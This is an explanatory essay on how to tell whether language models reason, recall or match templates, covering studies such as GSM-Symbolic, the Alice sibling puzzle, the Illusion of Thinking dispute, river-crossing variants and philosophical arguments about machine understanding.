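GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that has been online for years. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions.

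Changing only the names left most models close to their original scores, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also hypothesised that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

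In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed the published scores and pointed out that scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance even when a model's ability stays the same. Llama3-8B got 74 of the 100 original questions right and between about 69 and 81 on the new sets, which is within the range expected from chance. When they tested the 25 models individually, three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of an overall drop across small groups of unrelated models.

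Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for each question, so they couldn't use a paired test and had to treat the old and new questions as unrelated. That makes a real drop harder to detect, so the other 21 models may also have been affected.

They also found that some of the new questions had harder arithmetic. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the sums in this template correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the originals. This 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's total drop of 5.9 points in the experiment, but it comes from a single template.

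Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again, which gave them the result for every question. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that allows each question to have its own difficulty. In its simplest form it is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *aᵢ* + *b* × *v*,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *aᵢ* is how easy template *i* is, and *v* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The number *b* then measures the effect of the new version. (The US standards agency NIST has demonstrated mixed models on the results of 22 leading language models.)

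Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions tended to have larger numbers, and when they added number size to the formula, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except learned patterns. They didn't correct for running 20 tests, which would produce about one false alarm on average. But the experiment used only 100 original questions, so it could also have missed small drops.

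*GSM-Symbolic* also tested models on questions with irrelevant details. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but models such as o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model did much worse on such questions, and the drop was significant in the ICLR Blogposts analysis too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

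*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that many such details are ambiguous, because people don't usually mention small fruit for no reason. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the re-run used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on these, much as in the original experiment. On the 117 questions whose added details GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, scores fell by at most two points, which is compatible with no drop at all. But the filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions, since a detail that one model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for another to ignore. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering, it often disagreed with GPT-5.5 about which questions to keep.

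A modest drop remains in some 2024 models, partly because of harder arithmetic, and a larger one when the question contained a detail that could be read two ways.

### Large swings between near-identical questions

In another study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the differences were far too large to be noise. The models were told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. He has all of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has six sisters, the answer is seven.

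Four versions of the puzzle differed only in their numbers, all seven or less, and each was run at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. With 30 runs and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so chance can't explain such a gap. GPT-4's average over the four versions was 48%, which hides the differences between them.

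Nezhurina and colleagues then kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The models did well on all of these, and the swings mostly disappeared. The last question has the same answer as the original, so the models could read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and do the addition, but they had trouble seeing the family from the brother's point of view.

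An early version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reported a "dramatic breakdown" in all the leading models of the time. The 2026 version also covers reasoning models, which did clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, but its results varied widely from one set of numbers to another. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged over 70%, though their training data may have included similar questions.

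A low noise floor therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable result. If a model always solves one version and never solves another, repeated runs of each version will agree perfectly, and a tester who wrote only one version would draw the wrong conclusion. To learn how a model handles a role swap, a tester should write it with several sets of animals and report the score for each set as well as the average.

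### The Illusion of Thinking

River crossings were at the centre of a public argument in June 2025, when Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. Its version of the puzzle has *n* actors and their *n* agents. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this and other puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size.

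Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth move. Apple's researchers suggested that the models had seen few larger river crossings in training because they are rare on the web.

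Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the crossings with six or more pairs were impossible because the boat held only three. A correct answer that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero, the same as an answer that broke the rules. Lawsen doesn't report how many answers identified the impossibility, but whatever the number, those crossings can't count as evidence against the models.

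The second objection concerned the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move. Twelve disks would need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen would need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argued that the models were cutting their answers short before they reached the limit. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they did very well in a small number of trials. However, that program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it.

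Apple's researchers later removed the crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that most models failed from three pairs onwards, and that the first mistake in the eight-disk tower came after about 40 to 50 moves, long before any limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* partly supports the second point. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve the tower a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, and the model still failed at around eight disks.

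The river crossings were all solvable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each one ten times. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, and it reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three.

The crossing with 100 pairs is long but simple. One actor and agent take another pair across, return together, and repeat until everyone is across. Everyone stays with their own partner, so no rule is broken, and the plan takes 99 trips over and 98 back. A model only needs to find this two-step routine and repeat it. With five pairs and three places in the boat, two complete pairs can't travel together, so the solver has to split pairs up.

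The evidence does not support the claim that reasoning models in general collapse on river crossings. Some early 2025 models failed an 11-move crossing that another solved easily, and the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty. The failures on the Tower of Hanoi are better established, because neither impossible puzzles nor the token limit explains them.

### When published variants stop working

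Any variant a tester publishes can end up in the training data of later models. The Alice question became public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month. That model solved nearly all the published versions, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a very similar question about both Alice and Bob, which Nezhurina and colleagues hadn't yet published.

The researchers suspected contamination and tested whether it could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the Alice question. The model then solved most of the published versions but still did poorly on the question with both names. This shows that contamination can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case.

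A tester can use the same comparison to detect when a set of variants has become outdated, if they keep some items private from the start, as Patel and colleagues did with *GIM*. Sending private items to a company's model can still leak them, so it is best to use a service that doesn't train on customers' prompts. NIST has started a larger programme of this kind, which tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

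Generating new puzzles is the other defence, and it works best when they have more items than the original. Three items allow only four patterns of conflict: none, one pair, two pairs as in the original, and all three pairs, which can't be solved with a one-place boat. Any puzzle a program generates with three items and that boat is one of these under new names. Five items allow 34 patterns, and seven allow 1,044. Many of those are too easy or have no solution, but the checking program can discard them, and a tester can write a new story for each of the rest just before the test.

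## What each pattern of results shows and does not show

With fresh puzzles and enough repeated runs, a tester can list which river-crossing puzzles a model solves and which it fails. The list should differ depending on whether the model recalls answers, matches templates or derives solutions, but awkward names or a bad translation can cause some of the same failures.

### Six patterns

The table applies when the model reliably solves the original puzzle and the differences are larger than the noise floor. "Only" means that the model solves all the other versions.

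| Pattern | Explanation it favours | What else could cause it | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails renaming | Recall of the published answer | The new names are hard to keep apart or break into awkward tokens | Several sets of short, ordinary names, with a check for goats in the wrong answers |
| Passes renaming but fails the role swap | A template filled by kind of creature | The model takes the rule about the wolf and the cabbage for a slip | The version with a wolf, a goat and a sheep, where the rules match what real animals eat |
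| Fails only in translation | Misreading the language | The translation is faulty, or the grading program accepts only English | A request, in that language, for the forbidden pairs and the size of the boat |
| Fails only an equivalent rewording | Dependence on the usual form of the rules | The new wording is harder for anyone, or isn't really equivalent | A program's check of all 16 arrangements, then a trial of both wordings on people |
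| Fails only altered puzzles in familiar wording | Recall or template matching triggered by the wording | The model takes the change for the user's mistake | The same puzzle with a reason for the change, such as a hired ferry |
| Passes everything | Derivation, or a template filled from the rules | The variants have leaked into the training data, or are too easy | A new five-item crossing in which B and D conflict |

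Reading the rows together helps explain a failure. Suppose a model fails the puzzle with the lynx, the hare and the lettuce but solves the version with the familiar names and the big boat. Reciting the published answer would have given seven crossings for the big boat, so recall is a poor explanation for the failure, and trouble with the new names is a better one.

A model that fails only in Swahili has solved the role swap and the altered puzzles in English, so it can probably work from the rules when it understands them. If it solved the original puzzle in Swahili and could state the swapped rules in Swahili, but still moved the goat first, that would suggest it was recalling the original solution.

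Passing everything is the hardest result to interpret, because there are no wrong answers to examine.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to use recall, template matching or derivation on river crossings. The tester then estimates how likely each method is to pass two tests. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| | Recall | Template matching | Derivation |
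|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing a renamed puzzle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing an altered puzzle | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

To update with Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies the old probability of each method by the chance that the method would produce the observed result, then divides by the total so that the three new probabilities add up to 1. The starting probabilities are equal, so after a pass on the renamed puzzle the three methods are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9 to 0.95. These add up to 1.95, so the probability of recall drops to 0.1 / 1.95, or about 5%.

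| Results so far | Recall | Template matching | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Passes renaming | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Passes renaming and the altered puzzle | 0.4% | 24% | 76% |
| Passes renaming, fails the altered puzzle | 12% | 77% | 12% |

Passing the renamed puzzle is strong evidence against recall but hardly separates template matching from derivation. Passing the altered puzzle triples the odds of derivation over template matching (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), while failing it multiplies the odds of template matching over derivation by seven (0.7 / 0.1 = 7).

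The result depends a lot on the 0.3 chance that a template-matching model accounts for the bigger boat. If that chance were 0.6, a pass would raise the odds of derivation by a factor of only 1.5. The calculation also assumes that the two tests are independent given the method the model uses. Ten passes on the same altered puzzle don't triple the odds ten times, because a model that happens to handle that wording once will probably handle it every time.

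### When a failure understates the model

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Psychologists use this distinction to study subjects who can't explain what they know. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they don't know that things fall, or only because they have poor control of their hands. To find out, researchers showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

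Firestone also gives an example in which the failure persisted after researchers removed an obstacle. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

A tester can remove obstacles for a model by switching on reasoning mode, choosing names that are easy to tell apart and raising the token limit. If the model then solves the role swap, its earlier failure doesn't show that it couldn't follow the rules. If it still fails, a lack of competence becomes more likely.

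The distinction is harder to apply to a model that solves the big-boat puzzle in fresh wording but fails it in familiar wording. The model can handle the logic, so one could say the familiar wording distracts it. But checking whether a known solution fits the case at hand is arguably part of understanding a puzzle, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model understands this one.

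Comparisons with people can also mislead if they score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a study that had reported 90% accuracy for people on short but confusing statements. In one of these, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The intended answer is no, although many readers would assume that Cleo or Alice kissed her back.

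Goldberg and colleagues gave the same statements to 120 people. Those who could look back at the statement while answering got 85.2% right, those who couldn't got 73.0%, and GPT-4 got 81%. The people who could look back may be the fairer comparison, because a language model can draw on the whole prompt while it answers. OpenAI's newer o1 got everything right. Goldberg and colleagues also concluded that the earlier study had marked a quarter of the models' free-form answers too harshly or wrongly.

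### How familiar text can pull a derived answer off course

Familiar wording could also lower the score of a model that does derive its answers. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted such effects from how developers train language models. A model trained mostly to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

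One test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same complexity. It translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare form.

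A made-up example shows how this could affect a role swap. Suppose a model's tracking of the two banks favours "cabbage" over "goat" as the first load by 20 to 1, but the published solutions in its training data favour "goat" by 30 to 1. If the two influences multiply, "goat" is favoured by 3 to 2, and the model will usually give the published answer even though it has worked out the right one. With invented words, the second influence disappears and the right item is favoured by 20 to 1.

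If this happens, 0.9 is too high an estimate of the probability that a model that derives its answers will pass an altered puzzle in familiar wording. If the probability were 0.6, a failure would multiply the odds of template matching over derivation by 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 instead of 7.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't produce them. They mostly used simple prompts, and the models they tested are now old. Familiarity may affect a model's effort as well as its accuracy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out much more working in the planning tests when the names were disguised.

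### When a success overstates the model

A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Ananya (2024), in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which the solver must say what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree falls through a roof and the writer has to get "it" repaired. The language model RoBERTa could score over 80% on the challenge. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences so that they no longer made sense, RoBERTa still chose the intended answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was using some cue other than the meaning, perhaps that people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees.

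A tester can run a similar check on the puzzle with the blurple, the mantiple and the hoje by deleting both rules about what the farmer must not leave alone together. Without those rules, there is no reason to move the hoje first. If the model still moves it first more often than the other two, its success on the full puzzle may partly depend on the order of the list or the sound of the word.

People use unintended methods too. In *ConceptARC* puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), people stated 2,456 such rules, of which 2,212 were intended, 122 were correct but unintended, and 122 were wrong. When models found correct but unintended rules, they used words about objects noticeably less often than in their other rules. People showed no such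 drop, so the models' shortcuts were probably of a different kind.

Success in one area may also be weak evidence of success in another. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 79.9% of the tasks about centres but only 47.8% of those about horizontal and vertical. A model that solves every river-crossing puzzle might still fail the bridge and torch problem.

### Block's lookup table

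In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of success without understanding. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, and a simple machine stores them all. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the same exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could hold a sensible conversation about anything.

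A machine that looks up answers its programmers wrote in advance would answer every puzzle in this test correctly. However many variants a tester tries, a large enough lookup table could contain them all.

One reply is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a tester wants to find out how an actual model works, so the size of the table matters a great deal.

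For river-crossing puzzles with seven items named from a list of 1,000 everyday nouns, there are about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the names and 2²¹ ways to decide which of the 21 pairs conflict, which gives about 4 × 10²³ puzzles. A model with a trillion parameters that stored one puzzle in each would hold about one in 400 billion of them. If a model solves even a few puzzles picked at random from the difficult ones, it isn't looking up whole answers.

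The same argument is much weaker against template matching. Without the names, only 1,044 patterns of conflict remain, and a model could easily store a solution for each. With twelve items there are about 165 billion patterns, far too many for all of them to have appeared in its training data. But the plans also get longer, so a model might fail such a puzzle only because it lost track of the items.

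Søgaard (2025) similarly argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most language models are too small to memorise all their training data, so they need some other way to predict it. A model could still be recalling the wolf puzzle, however, because a model that can memorise only a small part of its training data is especially likely to memorise what it has seen most often.

### Stating a rule and applying it

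Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam may not be enough to test a model, even though it is enough to test a person. It works for people, they argue, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

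"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but mislabels some other example. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

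In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme. To see how common this was, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

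*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the study didn't test any people. It also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and it halves them all. But Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the post's halved rates for producing and editing them are wrong. Its author still accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly.

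The missing comparison with people is a serious gap, because the argument depends on people not failing in these ways. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than an experiment. They also tried longer exams, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly before they tested it further. This helped only modestly, but they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is 95% accurate on each question would do that only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

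They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate request, to judge whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32% of cases, while those of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, conflicted in 2%. R1 was still no better than the other models at applying concepts.

A tester can check a model's interpretation of the river-crossing rules completely, because the puzzle has only 16 arrangements to label as safe or unsafe. These can be labelled in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. If the tester describes each arrangement in a separate session and the model labels all 16 correctly for the role swap, it has interpreted the rules correctly. If it then moves the goat first when solving the puzzle, it has failed to use rules that it can apply when asked.

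Gaps like this can be very large. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests models on what characters in short stories know and how they will behave. On one test, a Llama model recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply them. Changing the prompts closed part of the gap, which suggests that the model had some ability that the original prompts didn't bring out. On another test, the gap was never more than 8.5 points.

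### Consistency over a long argument

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, Wentworth deliberately takes the sceptic's side and describes a different way a model can lack understanding. He compares a language model to someone with a bag full of small pictures cut from a map of the world. The model can join three or four pieces to answer a question but never assembles the whole map, so it doesn't detect contradictions between the pieces. He has often seen models define a symbol in a mathematical proof and later use it with a different meaning.

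Commenters on the essay replied that humans do this too. One said that students and professional mathematicians make the same kind of mistake in proofs. Another remembered someone who advised video game players to build a certain thing as soon as possible, then posted a priority list with it near the bottom. Wentworth's argument allows for some inconsistency in people, since he claims that they tend to notice and repair it, though he says he isn't very confident of that.

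One commenter suggested testing a model by mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking it to put both proofs back together. A river-crossing version could mix the steps of two plans for different puzzles with the same animals. Each step would make sense by itself, so the model would have to keep track of who is on which bank in both plans.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

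In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, gave much stronger evidence of what models can do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release, following several independent checks.

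Recall can't explain this result, because there was no proof to remember. Many of the steps may follow familiar patterns, but no existing template covered the whole argument. The proof is also evidence that work done with a model can stay consistent over a long argument, since Lean would reject a step that relied on a symbol meaning two different things. It doesn't show that Claude kept everything consistent unaided, because a proof checker can catch such errors along the way.

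Alpöge also contributed to the proof. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore the joint work of Alpöge, Claude and a proof checker, though by his account Claude did a large share of it.

None of this shows how a model answers a particular familiar puzzle. A model that can derive an answer may still recite a published one, especially if it has to reply quickly and the wording is famous. Similarly, the readers who misjudged GPT-4's answer to the lion puzzle presumably could have checked the rules, but didn't because they recognised the riddle.

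In the illustrative calculation, the proof might justify a higher starting probability for derivation, say 80%, with 10% each for recall and template matching. If the model then passed the renamed puzzle and failed the altered one, the probability of derivation would fall to about 51% and that of template matching would rise to about 42%. Even a tester who began confident in the model would then have good reason to doubt that it had derived its answer to that puzzle.

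### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

Block concluded from his lookup table that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. If he is right, no set of puzzles can prove that a model understands them. He accepts that Martians whose processing is very different from ours could be intelligent, but he doesn't count merely passing on someone else's thinking as intelligence. His example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. A model that recites the medieval solution to the river crossing is doing something similar.

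McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table needn't contain anyone else's thinking. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into an enormous table that gives the same answers. Anyone who would credit the program with a mind should credit the table with one too. He also points out that the argument needs a time limit fixed in advance, because otherwise a simple table wouldn't be enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for another reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

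This dispute is about a machine that nobody can build. There is also a practical reason to examine the internals of real models, because a model that uses the rules to fill in an old template gives the same answers as one that derives them, wherever the template fits.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the inner workings of models already provides evidence of understanding. They distinguish three levels:

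- Conceptual understanding means having one internal feature that connects the many ways in which a thing can appear.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts and keeping track of changes.
- Principled understanding means having a compact mechanism that produces many facts, in place of a memorised list.

Their main example of the first level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge, so the feature affected the model's answers and did not merely correlate with the bridge.

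In a river crossing, keeping track of who is on which bank would belong to the second level, and a general method for any set of conflicts would belong to the third. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models keep their simpler shortcuts alongside these mechanisms, so the useful question is which mechanism produces the answer to a given task. Researchers who found a general method for river crossings inside a model would still need to intervene during the wolf puzzle itself to show that the model uses the method there, as with the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

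*Line Goes Up?* (2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of research and from tests with deliberately misleading inputs. It argues that models often fail to learn representations that would let them generalise, and that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general ability. The two views are partly compatible, since a model could have a general mechanism for one task and only shortcuts for another.

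*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from understanding. It argues that a model can learn to reason by imitating reasoning, as children learn many skills by copying others. On this view, a model that derives the seven crossings is reasoning, but without understanding, and its reasoning is more likely to break down on matters of common sense.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's words mean anything to it. Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is a matter of the first kind. He finds five positions in the literature:

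1. Models have only syntax and no semantics.
2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics.
3. They have both, because their internal representations have a structure similar to the world's.
4. They have both, because they belong to the chain of speakers and writers who pass words on.
5. They have inferential semantics, and only chatbots trained on human feedback can have referential semantics too.

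Søgaard defends a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. He argues that the first would require models to have memorised all their inferences, which doesn't fit their success on new data. To argue against the fifth, he imagines a model already so good that training on feedback leaves it unchanged. The versions before and after training would be identical, yet the fifth position implies that only one of them understands what its words refer to.

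River-crossing tests mainly provide evidence about inferential semantics. A model can solve the puzzle with the blurple, the mantiple and the hoje using only the relations stated in the prompt, and "blurple" doesn't refer to anything in the world.
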